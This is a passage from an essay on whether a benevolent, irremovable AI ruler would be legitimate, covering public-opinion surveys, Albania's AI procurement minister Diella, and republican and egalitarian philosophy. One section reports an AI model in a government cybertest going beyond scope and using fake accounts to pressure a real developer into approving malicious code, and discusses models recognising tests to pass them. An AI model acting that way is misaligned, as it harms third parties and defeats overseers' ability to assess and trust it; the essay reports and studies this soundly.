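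Tyler, Lind and Huo found that, with human authorities, what people prefer beforehand can differ from what satisfies them afterwards. So even a vote for an AI ruler would be a poor guide to how people would feel under it.

### What people want from AI in government

The students could choose only between a stranger and an algorithm. When people can also choose to decide for themselves, far fewer choose a machine. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. It found that 36.6% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community's decisions to be made, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide.

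Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so this was not mainly a dislike of machines. About half wanted to make the decision themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Among the few willing to hand over the decision, nearly a third preferred to give it to an AI.

CIP also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group accepted one explanation, that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. A better track record would not answer that objection. The objection sounds like a demand for control, but it could also be relational, since someone who has to live with a rule is a fellow member of the group in a way that a machine is not.

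CIP's participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, so they do not represent any country. Pew Research Center surveyed a national sample of 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Of these adults, 60% opposed AI having a role in deciding how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

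Support for AI rule can vary greatly with the question asked. In a poll by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, 41% of likely American voters under 40 said they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy, while 49% would oppose it. These respondents judged a single proposal, whereas CIP's could say that they would rather decide for themselves. Some of the 41% may also dislike their politicians more than they like the idea of an AI ruler.

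People seem more comfortable giving a machine part of the power than all of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

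Actual voters have shown little enthusiasm for AI politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists examples in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan that attracted more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections.

### Albania's minister for public procurement

Albania has appointed an AI to its cabinet. In January 2025 the government launched Diella, a chatbot whose name means "sun". Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become the minister responsible for public procurement, which covers everything the state buys from private companies.

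Rama justified the appointment almost entirely by Diella's neutrality. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that public tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), described Diella's main job as assessing every bid independently and objectively. The newspaper Koha reports that Rama later called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair.

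The bias he had in mind was much more serious than favoring people who like the same paintings. Weeks after the appointment, anti-corruption prosecutors announced the indictment of the deputy prime minister. According to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025), they alleged that she had manipulated the procurement of a €190 million tunnel project. Albanians therefore had good reason to want a decision-maker with no relatives to favor, even if they would not have wanted one had public tenders been less corrupt.

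Diella has much less legal power than its title suggests. According to Tirana Times, Article 3 of the presidential decree appointing the government makes Rama directly responsible for Diella. In August 2026, almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Rama was still saying Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had not fully explained how. There is therefore no clear record of Diella's decisions for judging whether it is neutral.

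It is also unclear what a company could do if it lost a contract because of Diella. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but being able to check a decision does not by itself let anyone reverse it. Companies can already appeal against Albanian tenders, but the government has yet to explain the rules that would determine whether they could appeal against a score from Diella.

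Opposition members protested so loudly when Rama presented Diella to parliament that the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. *Corruption in Albania*, an online encyclopedia article, mentions constitutional criticism about accountability, oversight and Diella's legal status. Parliament can question a human minister, a prime minister can dismiss one, and a court can send one to prison. These powers exist partly to make ministers careful, but they don't deter a program.

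Making Rama responsible gives parliament a human to question, but it weakens the claim to neutrality. Either he can control what Diella does, and it is only as independent as he allows, or he can't, and he has to answer for decisions that are not his. Rama seems relaxed about the first possibility. Anliker, writing in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, quotes him calling Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father". Diella has no relatives to favour, but its decisions may still favour Rama.

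### The investigation of the agency that built it

In December 2025, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors acted against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI. Tirana Times (2025) reported measures against eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director, whom prosecutors suspected of systematically manipulating public contracts.

According to IntelliNews's summary of a 2026 account by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. AKSHI's director and deputy director and two owners of technology companies face charges, but prosecutors had not indicted any of them by August and the investigation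 was continuing. Police later that month arrested a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of being a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times (2026).

Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that is true, he had a right of appeal and was using it, but it was of little use without protection from people who stood to lose from his appeals. A machine that scored the bids perfectly would not have provided that protection.

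None of this shows that Diella is biased, and the contract to develop it was not among the tenders that prosecutors consider suspect. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), Sula calls Diella a smokescreen for corruption, but the known facts fit a less sinister explanation just as well. A government under pressure from the European Union to reduce corruption may have wanted a quick and visible success, and asked the agency that already had a chatbot.

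On September 25, 2026, Rama defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. Those aims are reasonable for a chatbot that helps people use government services, and much easier to meet than a promise to remove all corruption from public tenders.

### Whether neutrality can belong to the machine alone

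A machine that applies its rules impartially can still give a contract to the wrong company if somebody else writes the rules. Suppose two firms bid for a software contract, and a machine scores each out of 100 for price and for experience. The cheaper firm gets 100 for price and 60 for experience, while the more expensive firm gets 80 and 100. If price counts for 70% of the score, the cheaper firm wins by 88 to 86. If price counts for 50%, the more expensive firm wins by 90 to 80. The machine treats both firms alike, but an official who can guess the bids and set the weights can choose the winner.

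The official could also demand a certificate that only one firm holds, or leave a damaging document out of the file. In the New York Times article *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, Jakes asks whether people could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption or feed it false data. The article also includes a reply that the government has not interfered with Diella. That may be true, but a bidder would have to take it on trust, and Rama had offered the machine as a way to avoid trusting officials.

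The algorithm in Hamburg also depended on people. Its standard of fairness came from 506 survey respondents, and a different group would have given it different odds. This did little harm because the researchers had no stake in who got the tokens and told participants truthfully where the standard came from. The algorithm was neutral partly because the researchers were. AKSHI could not give Diella much neutrality in this way, since it reports directly to the prime minister and its leaders are under investigation.

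People don't always connect a machine with those behind it. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 36.9% of people in its surveys distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots. Respondents may have been thinking of the help they get with recipes and emails, where a company has little reason to cheat them. If people think about a government machine in the same way, it could still seem neutral after its operators had lost the public's trust. This would help a corrupt operator, who could send every decision through the machine and point out that it has no relatives to favor.

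People could also wrongly distrust a neutral machine. Tirana Times describes a fabricated story about the "Albanian minister" that a Russian politician presented as proof of the dangers of AI. People who can't inspect a machine will struggle to tell a false accusation from a true one, so this mistake could be as easy to make as trusting a biased machine.

A good audit would let people judge the machine without having to trust the people who run it. Auditors could submit the same bid under several company names and see whether the score changed. They could also publish the weights and let losing firms recalculate their results. But they would need access to the system the government actually uses, not a copy prepared for their visit, and they would have to examine how officials write the tenders as well as how the machine scores the bids.

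The benevolent AI ruler has no owner who could corrupt it, but somebody had to choose its weights, and residents could reasonably ask who chose them and whom the choice favoured. They could also test the housing system by resubmitting the woman's application under a different surname. If her chances improved, they would know the system was biased but could not correct it.

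## Whether a kind AI that no one can remove dominates the people it rules

Suppose the residents resubmit the woman's application under a dozen surnames and find no bias, and she leaves her hearing feeling respected and accepts the refusal. The housing system has then done well by the measures psychologists use. But those measures record how people feel, and people can be content under a power that nobody should have over them.

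The best-known argument against a ruler no one can remove, even a kind one, comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome. Its leading contemporary defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit.

### The kindly master

Suppose a Roman slave has a master who is fond of him, has never hit him, and lets him marry, trade and travel as he likes. This kindness makes the slave's life better, but republicans think he is still unfree, because he does everything by his master's leave and the master could withdraw it tomorrow. They consider it absurd to define freedom as nobody getting in your way, since that would make this slave free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans locate the wrong in what the master is able to do, even if he is unwilling to do it.

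Pettit (2026) gives his current version of this idea in *Domination and Subordination*. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere more or less at will in her basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a good life in her society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. His example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The employees have latitude only by the employer's permission. They may not know about the employer's power, and someone who discovers such a power years later learns that she was less free than she thought.

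Refusing the woman a larger flat may not count as interference, since it withholds a benefit instead of taking away an option she had. But a ruler with final authority over housing could also evict her. On Pettit's account, having that power is enough for domination, provided that the AI has a will of its own, which some philosophers deny.

Pettit uses Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, to illustrate how little difference goodwill makes. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. Even if he meant her only good and regretted having the power, she would remain dominated until the law changed. Pettit argues that Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks the deeper wrong is being another person's inferior, has to judge the case differently, because on Kolodny's view Torvald's goodwill could be enough to solve Nora's problem.

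### Well-kept pets

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI. The title answers a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, rejects Sparrow's argument but lays it out in steps, which come down to these:

1. We should want to be free.
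2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

"Arbitrarily" here means that the people affected have no control over the interference, so even a wise, fair and carefully reasoned decision can be arbitrary.

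Sparrow spends most of the paper arguing that an AI's power over us would be arbitrary even if the AI were friendly. A dog allowed to roam the house can do so only for as long as its owner lets it. Even if a friendly AI interfered only for our own good, Sparrow argues, it would still be a dictator, because power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

Sparrow argues that an AI ruler can't avoid dominating people just by asking what they want and carrying it out, because a ruler's power has to be "hostage to reason". The ruler must give people reasons they can accept and be unable to go ahead if they aren't convinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence could outwit anyone who tried to overthrow it. The housing system meets at most half of this standard, since it listens and explains but goes ahead whether or not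 people are convinced.

A designer might instead try to guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks this would not be enough, because the AI could still harm us if it wanted to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that an AI with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Locking in the AI's aims would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what is good for us.

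Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. This fits the benevolent AI ruler poorly, because flattery is an attempt at influence and nobody can influence this ruler. The comparison with pets also understates, in one respect, how much the residents have lost. They used to run their own housing office, whereas a dog could not manage its own life in a city, so its owner isn't taking over anything the dog used to do.

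Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to build superintelligent AI. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards the prospect as a threat.

### The comparison with God

Luck asks whether Sparrow's argument also gives us reason to hope that God does not exist. Luck uses a minimal philosophical conception of God, based on the work of Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational impulses, and therefore perfectly good. This God might never intervene in the world, yet everything Sparrow says about a friendly AI seems to apply. Only God's own goodness would protect us, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject some step of the argument.

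Luck rejects the claim that we should want to be free, or at least completely free, using two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilization that might threaten it. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck concludes that the second AI is the better one to have, even though it dominates us.

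Luck derives an ideal of "optimal" freedom from this. If we have a dominator, we should want it to give us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to step in when that is right. Such a dominator would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing all of the parents' unchecked power would deprive children of care and intimacy. She adds that parents should choose the least dominating arrangement they can.

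These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but Luck sometimes claims more than that. Somebody might want God to exist because they hope to see their dead parents again, and still think the loss of freedom is bad. Stopping a galactic massacre would outweigh a great deal, but that doesn't make the power to stop it harmless. Luck concludes that if a friendly AI would be bad, the loss of freedom to the right kind of agent would not be the reason. The examples support only the weaker claim that this loss might not be decisive.

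Setting up an AI ruler also differs greatly from wanting God to exist. Nobody appoints God, and God in Luck's sense is good by definition. People would have to build the AI, choose its aims and decide to make it irremovable, and they could get any of this wrong. Luck acknowledges this and is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

### Whether goodness limits power

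Republican theorists mostly think that an agent who would never do harm still has the power to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on their view self-restraint by the powerful cannot even reduce domination. Pettit has allowed one exception, for inner obstacles that disable a person as a deep-seated neurosis does. A master's kindness doesn't disable him in this way, since he could still lose his temper, or fall into debt and sell the slave.

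A machine's values might be unalterable. If engineers could make a system as incapable of cruelty as a working calculator is of getting a sum wrong, it is hard to see why that should count for less than a neurosis that prevents a human master from being cruel. This incapacity would not obviously stop the system from being an agent. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. So the republican case against a ruler with unalterably good values is weaker than the case against a kindly master.

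But good values leave a lot undecided. Pettit distinguishes three powers a state can have over its people: to keep them from leaving, to single some of them out, and to choose the general laws everyone lives under. A reliably good ruler would presumably not use the first two, since it would let the woman move away and treat like cases alike. It would still have to make the general laws, including those on whose need for a flat comes first, and two equally well-meaning rulers could disagree about those.

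Critics have long complained that republican theorists see domination everywhere. A gentle giant could overpower any of his neighbours, but it seems silly to say that he dominates them all. One reply is that what matters is what someone can do without being punished, and the giant would go to prison if he attacked a neighbour. This reply also covers parents and carers in places with decent laws, but it doesn't cover a benevolent AI ruler that nobody can punish.

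### Serving people's interests without answering to them

Pettit once described arbitrary power as power that nothing forces to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. The power of an AI built to track people's interests might therefore seem not to be arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend a related view, on which power is not arbitrary if it tracks what is good for everyone as citizens. The usual objection is that people disagree about what that is, so some will experience any official answer as somebody else's will.

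Whether a kind AI ruler dominates people depends largely on whose judgment it follows. An AI that follows its own judgment about what is good for a person could be right every time without ever hearing from her. If it instead follows what she says she wants, her words change its decisions, so it is no longer a ruler that nobody can influence.

Even a ruler that did whatever people asked might not be under their control. Suppose a driver takes a passenger wherever she says, but has locked the doors and only he can open them. The car follows her wishes, but she doesn't control it, because she could do nothing if he stopped feeling obliging. Pettit now speaks of control where he used to speak of tracking, which makes this difference clearer.

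Frank Lovett, another republican, once proposed a more forgiving test, under which power does not dominate if effective, publicly known rules reliably constrain it, whether or not the people under it helped write them. The housing system might pass, since it applies the same rules to everyone. But Lovett accepted that apartheid might also have passed if officials had strictly followed its rules, although it would still have been oppressive. That is a serious objection to his definition. And unless something outside the ruler enforces the rules, the ruler is still only restraining itself.

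### One vote among thousands

A defender of the AI ruler could say that the woman would not control an elected council either, because in a city with 100,000 voters she could not dismiss it by herself.

Pettit agrees that no citizen can personally command the state. He argues that people can instead have an equal share in a system of elections, courts and protest that keeps the state in check. The system is good enough if those who lose have reason to think the decision was "just tough luck" and not necessarily the work of a hostile will. His example is someone who discovers that the state plans to build a prison in their backyard.

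Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to check the state would also be strong enough to dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that voters and protesters are a team with a limited set of ready-made plans and can't make new ones. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can jointly prevent collisions, but they can't jointly attack cyclists, because they have no shared plan for doing so.

Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about mere possibilities, since any group of strangers might conceivably gang up on you. Pettit answers by distinguishing the power of an existing agent from the possibility that a dominating agent will form. Strangers who might band together do not dominate anyone yet. The benevolent AI ruler is already in office, so Kolodny's objection would not show that it doesn't dominate people, even if Pettit's answer failed.

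The tough-luck test creates a difficulty for Pettit, though. A ruler whose goodwill was certain would give the woman an excellent reason to attribute her refusal to bad luck. If passing the test were all that mattered, she would not need a vote. So Pettit must think a share in control matters for some further reason, and one vote in 100,000 is a very small share. It looks more valuable when many people have the same complaint. If 60,000 voters think the council treats tenants badly, they can replace it, whereas no number of them could replace the AI. Pettit calls his account a sketch, meant to show that popular control is coherent, not that it is feasible.

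### Taking goodwill on trust

The argument so far assumes that the ruler is benevolent. But an authority can show the signs of trustworthiness described in the relational model without having good intentions. A courteous hearing looks the same whether the system cares about the woman or has merely learned that courtesy keeps tenants quiet. A human official can fake concern too, but colleagues and neighbours see him off duty. With an AI, people must rely largely on tests and on what its developers tell them.

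Tests of an AI's behavior can be hard to interpret. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this was not ordinary use. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been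 able to tell that they were being tested.

That disagreement matters a great deal when assessing a would-be ruler. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system means well, and well-meaning systems pass a set of tests 99% of the time. If ill-meaning systems pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to about 99%. If ill-meaning systems can recognize the tests and so pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the assessor's confidence at about 90%.

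An AI is misaligned when it has aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely in the company's models. It cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its assessment of their behaviour. One limitation the report acknowledges is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

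Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed this case for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it tested the company's reasoning rather than the models.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Pettit could use this as an example of domination without interference, because the reviewers wrote what they thought but needed permission to publish it from the company they were assessing.

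Access has since improved. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later, and could redact only non-public information. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covered AI speeding up AI research, which is probably easier to measure than a model's motives. A city's residents would usually know far less than METR does.

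When people can't check a ruler's goodwill, being able to remove it protects them if that goodwill fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the housing system's aims go wrong. Over thirty years, the chance that this happens at least once is about 26%. Residents who vote every four years can limit the damage to a few years if they notice the problem. If no one could remove the benevolent AI ruler, the damage would last indefinitely. Voters might remove a good system in anger, but the less they know about its motives, the more that risk is worth taking.

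### If people could be sure

If researchers could prove, in a way ordinary residents can check, that an AI means well and always will, residents would no longer need control as insurance against bad motives. Pettit anticipates this argument. He separates the worry that someone will probably interfere from the worry that someone has the power to interfere, and holds that the second remains however unlikely interference is.

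How much that second worry should weigh on its own is less clear. The example of the kindly master is meant to show that it weighs a lot, but real slaves could never be certain of their master's kindness, and the law treated them as property. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that it has several sufficient causes. Pettit uses the remark against Kolodny, but it also makes slavery a poor test of whether uncontrolled power is wrong by itself. Pettit's everyday test for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a tenant with proof of the ruler's goodwill would have no reason to fear the ruler.

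The objection survives most clearly for the choices that goodwill leaves open, where Luck's ideal of optimal freedom counts against the benevolent AI ruler. An agent that wanted people to be as free as possible might keep the power to prevent a massacre. It would have no such reason to keep the power to rank asthma above bad knees, because residents could vote on that without doing anything terrible. It would let them set the housing rules and hear appeals, and would step in only if they tried something monstrous. If it kept every decision for itself, it would dominate them more than its own good aims required.

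## Whether rule by a machine makes people unequal or disrespects them

Republicans object to the power an irremovable ruler has over people, while some egalitarian philosophers object to the rank that ruling gives one person over another. The egalitarians think the kindly master wrongs his slave mainly by outranking him, so for them it matters a great deal whether a machine can outrank anyone.

Niko Kolodny, who has developed this view in the most detail, argues in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can stand above you by having more power, more authority (meaning that people generally obey their orders), or more respect and courtesy from others. In one of his examples, a boss has equally good business reasons to fire a worker and to keep him. Firing the worker would not wrong him, but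 threatening to fire him unless he washes the boss's car would, even though the threat gives him a chance to keep his job. Kolodny thinks this is because the boss uses his position for a private purpose, and so makes the worker subject to him personally.

Governments create the same problem on a larger scale. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) quotes Kolodny's remark that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Kolodny thinks several conditions can make its power acceptable. Officials should hold power only for reasons unconnected with their own interests, they should have no more discretion than those reasons require, and citizens should have equal influence over them. People are then subject to an office more than to the person who occupies it.

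That helps because Kolodny thinks only a natural person can be anyone's superior. He concludes that it is a category mistake to ask whether someone is the equal or the inferior of Indonesia or Procter and Gamble.

Another of Kolodny's examples comes very close to the benevolent AI ruler. In it, ascetic warriors run a society, give everyone exactly what they are due and gain nothing for themselves. Kolodny thinks the warriors are still an upper class. If a machine replaced them and made the same decisions, everyone would get the same things, but there would be no upper class.

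*Democracy and Social Equality* (Cox 2022) questions whether the warriors are obviously an upper class. It argues that unequal political power is bad for social equality only because people can use it to create other inequalities or to extract special consideration from those with less power. A machine that wanted no special consideration would do well by this standard too. According to Sharp, even Kolodny now leaves open whether people can be equals without democracy.

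### Rules that apply themselves

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that people who care about freedom and equality have strong reasons to welcome machines into government. They define rule by automation as replacing human discretion in administering, enforcing or judging the law with an automated process. A simple example is a camera that tickets drivers who run red lights.

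Laws limit what officials can do, but officials still have to interpret them. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" largely decides what counts as reasonable. Sparks and Jayaram argue that the person searched depends on the officer's will, even if the officer means well. Domination in Pettit's sense requires an agent that can intentionally interfere with people. An automated system has no will or intentions, so it cannot dominate anyone, and nobody has to worry about its mood or about showing it enough deference.

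Sparks and Jayaram's argument about equality draws on Kolodny's earlier work. A lottery for military service gives nobody any influence over the result, so everyone's influence is equal and no faction can take the lottery over. Kolodny also saw an advantage in old laws, because the people who wrote them are dead and the dead cannot be our social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think that machines share this advantage and, unlike the dead, can apply the law to new cases.

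One objection is that a machine only passes on the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, people are better off under general rules fixed in advance than under an official who decides case by case, because they know what to expect and don't need to win the official's favour. But they accept that many republicans would want more. If a bank's algorithm decides who gets a loan, and customers can neither contest its decisions nor influence the people who run the bank, the algorithm serves only the bankers. A government system avoids this fault if the people's representatives adopt it, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if it relies only on factors that everyone can accept. The benevolent AI ruler fails the second condition, since nobody can overrule it.

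### A machine that makes the laws

Sparks and Jayaram discuss machines that apply laws citizens still make. If the city council voted to put sick children before frail grandparents, a machine that followed this rule would carry out the residents' decision. The benevolent AI ruler chooses the rule itself. If it has no will, it still cannot dominate anyone in Sparks and Jayaram's sense. But the rule it chooses perhaps comes from its designers' choices or from patterns in its training data, and the residents have no control over either. Sparks and Jayaram therefore can't use their best answer to the objection about designers here.

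Living people can usually repeal old laws, so keeping one is partly their own choice. The city's residents would not have that choice about the machine, so it would not be just like an old law, even after its designers died.

The argument changes again if the machine has goals of its own. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI with something equivalent to a will as remote from their concerns, but rule by such AI is now a serious proposal. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought argues that humans should hand control to philosophically reflective AIs, which it predicts will be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions. Such an AI could dominate people, because it would be the kind of agent that Sparks and Jayaram say today's systems are not. Unlike with the benevolent AI ruler, though, people with good arguments might have some influence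 over it, because the essay proposes that AIs should sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments.

On Kolodny's view, a machine with a will still could not be anyone's superior, because it would not be a natural person. But his reason for excluding artificial persons is weaker for such a machine. It is hard to say what it would mean to be Indonesia's inferior, partly because nobody deals with Indonesia face to face. But the housing system greets the woman, judges her claim and tells her where she will live. If a wise visitor from another planet ruled the city this way, it would be odd to say that the residents had no superior just because the visitor was not human. An AI with a will seems more like the visitor than like Indonesia.

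Kolodny could accept all this and still object to the AI on other grounds. According to Pettit, Kolodny allows that being subject to "alien power" may be objectionable, but thinks being inferior to another person is more clearly so. Sharp's main criticism is that Kolodny never explains why inferiority is bad in itself. If the explanation is that hierarchy denies people the respect they are owed as agents, it might well apply to rule by a machine too.

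If the machine serves a few owners, they can be the residents' superiors even if a machine cannot. Kolodny notes that when a family owns a slave together, the slave may be inferior to each member of the family. The owners of a ruling machine would be superior to the residents in the same way. The benevolent AI ruler has no owners, but a real system might follow the advice of a dozen engineers and ignore everyone else's, which would give those engineers much more power than their neighbours.

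### Rule by whoever knows best

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when an AI decides better than any person or group of people could.

Objections based on political inequality could fail against an AI that rules everyone. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that taking the vote away from people judged incompetent would devalue them and so damage public debate. But if an AI takes over from everyone, no group of voters remains who could think themselves better than the rest. Estlund notes that many defenders of democracy appeal to a right to equal power over political outcomes, but people under an AI ruler would have equal power because none of them would have any.

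Other objections are harder to answer. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the worry that rule by experts would have bad results from the worry that it imposes values on people, an imposition that may be wrong even if the results are good. Making the AI more accurate would address only the worry about results.

Donahue's own objection is that epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. Imagine that a city has always kept one ethnic group out of its better housing. If the residents argue about this for years and finally vote to end it, they have achieved something together that their children can be proud of. If an AI ends it overnight, the excluded families get better homes sooner, but the change is not the residents' achievement.

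Donahue's objection applies to every version of the benevolent AI ruler, because it does not require the ruler to have a will or to be anyone's superior. But the people harmed by leaving residents the opportunity for moral achievement may not be the ones who benefit from it. If a council would give 50 of 500 flats to the wrong families and the machine only 5, then leaving the decision to the council means that 45 more families miss out on a flat they should have had. The residents might also vote to keep the excluded group out, and build up a record of moral failure instead. And they could achieve a good deal outside government, for example by taking in refugees. So Donahue's objection seems a better reason to leave a city's largest moral questions to its residents than to let them decide who gets each flat.

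### Whether denying people a say is disrespectful

The relational model can also support an argument against the benevolent AI ruler. Among adults who share a town, one of the clearest signs that someone counts is that the others ask for her judgment and sometimes act on it. The AI ruler never acts on anyone's judgment. Someone living under this ruler could reasonably conclude that her judgment counts for nothing in public life, however politely the ruler listens. If she is right, full respect requires some influence, and courtesy is only part of it.

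*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related argument that blind deference to an AI undermines a basis of people's self-respect, their sense that their claims on others carry weight because they are the ones making them. People normally authorize a government on conditions and can withdraw their support. But if they regard an AI as superintelligent, none of them will seem qualified to resist its judgment, so they will defer to it blindly.

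The 1990 goal-setting experiment is evidence against the strongest form of this argument, because letting students speak too late to affect the decision still raised their fairness ratings. But it raised them less than letting students speak in time did, which fits the weaker claim that denying people influence takes away some of the respect a hearing would otherwise show. The experiment also didn't permanently exclude the students from anything important.

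Deferring to someone who knows better is also not always humiliating. A patient is unlikely to feel insulted if her surgeon ignores her opinion about where to cut. But she can veto the most important decision, whether to operate at all, while the woman in the housing office can't veto anything the system decides.

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that the case for democracy rests mainly on avoiding insult. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) disputes the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's suggestion that domination denies people equal status as a "normative authority", or a voice worth hearing. He replies that a learned slave might be well worth hearing and still be socially inferior. So even if the AI ruler sincerely admired the woman's opinions, its admiration would not make her anyone's equal.

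### Everyone excluded alike

A supporter of the ruler can reply that exclusion insults people mainly when it is selective. If a country lets men vote but not women, women can see that it ranks their judgment below men's. Under the AI ruler, a professor has no more say than a bus driver, and a resident has no reason to think that the city values her neighbour's judgment above hers. This is a good reply if a person's standing depends only on her rank within her group.

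An AI ruler could leave its subjects equal to one another and still treat them all as wards, people for whom a guardian makes decisions. Children in an orphanage may be equal in this way. An adult treated as a ward has a complaint even if every other adult is treated the same, because she is comparing her treatment with what a competent adult is owed, not with what her neighbours get. The ruler's kindness does not answer this complaint, since a good guardian is also kind.

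We do not normally appoint a guardian for an adult just because an expert would judge better. A man who is bad with money keeps control of his wages even if his sister is an accountant, because he only needs to be competent enough. The ruler's supporter might say that adults are like children next to a superintelligent AI, but building a cleverer machine would not make adults less competent than they were before.

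Kolodny (2023) creates a different problem for this complaint by explaining objections to paternalism, too, as objections to being another's inferior. If only people can be superiors, residents could not object on this ground to a machine that acted as their guardian. But suppose the AI locked away everyone's cigarettes for their health. Many smokers would surely be as indignant as if the mayor had done it. Some would just be angry at losing their cigarettes, but others would object that the machine was treating them like children, and it is hard to see why they would be mistaken.

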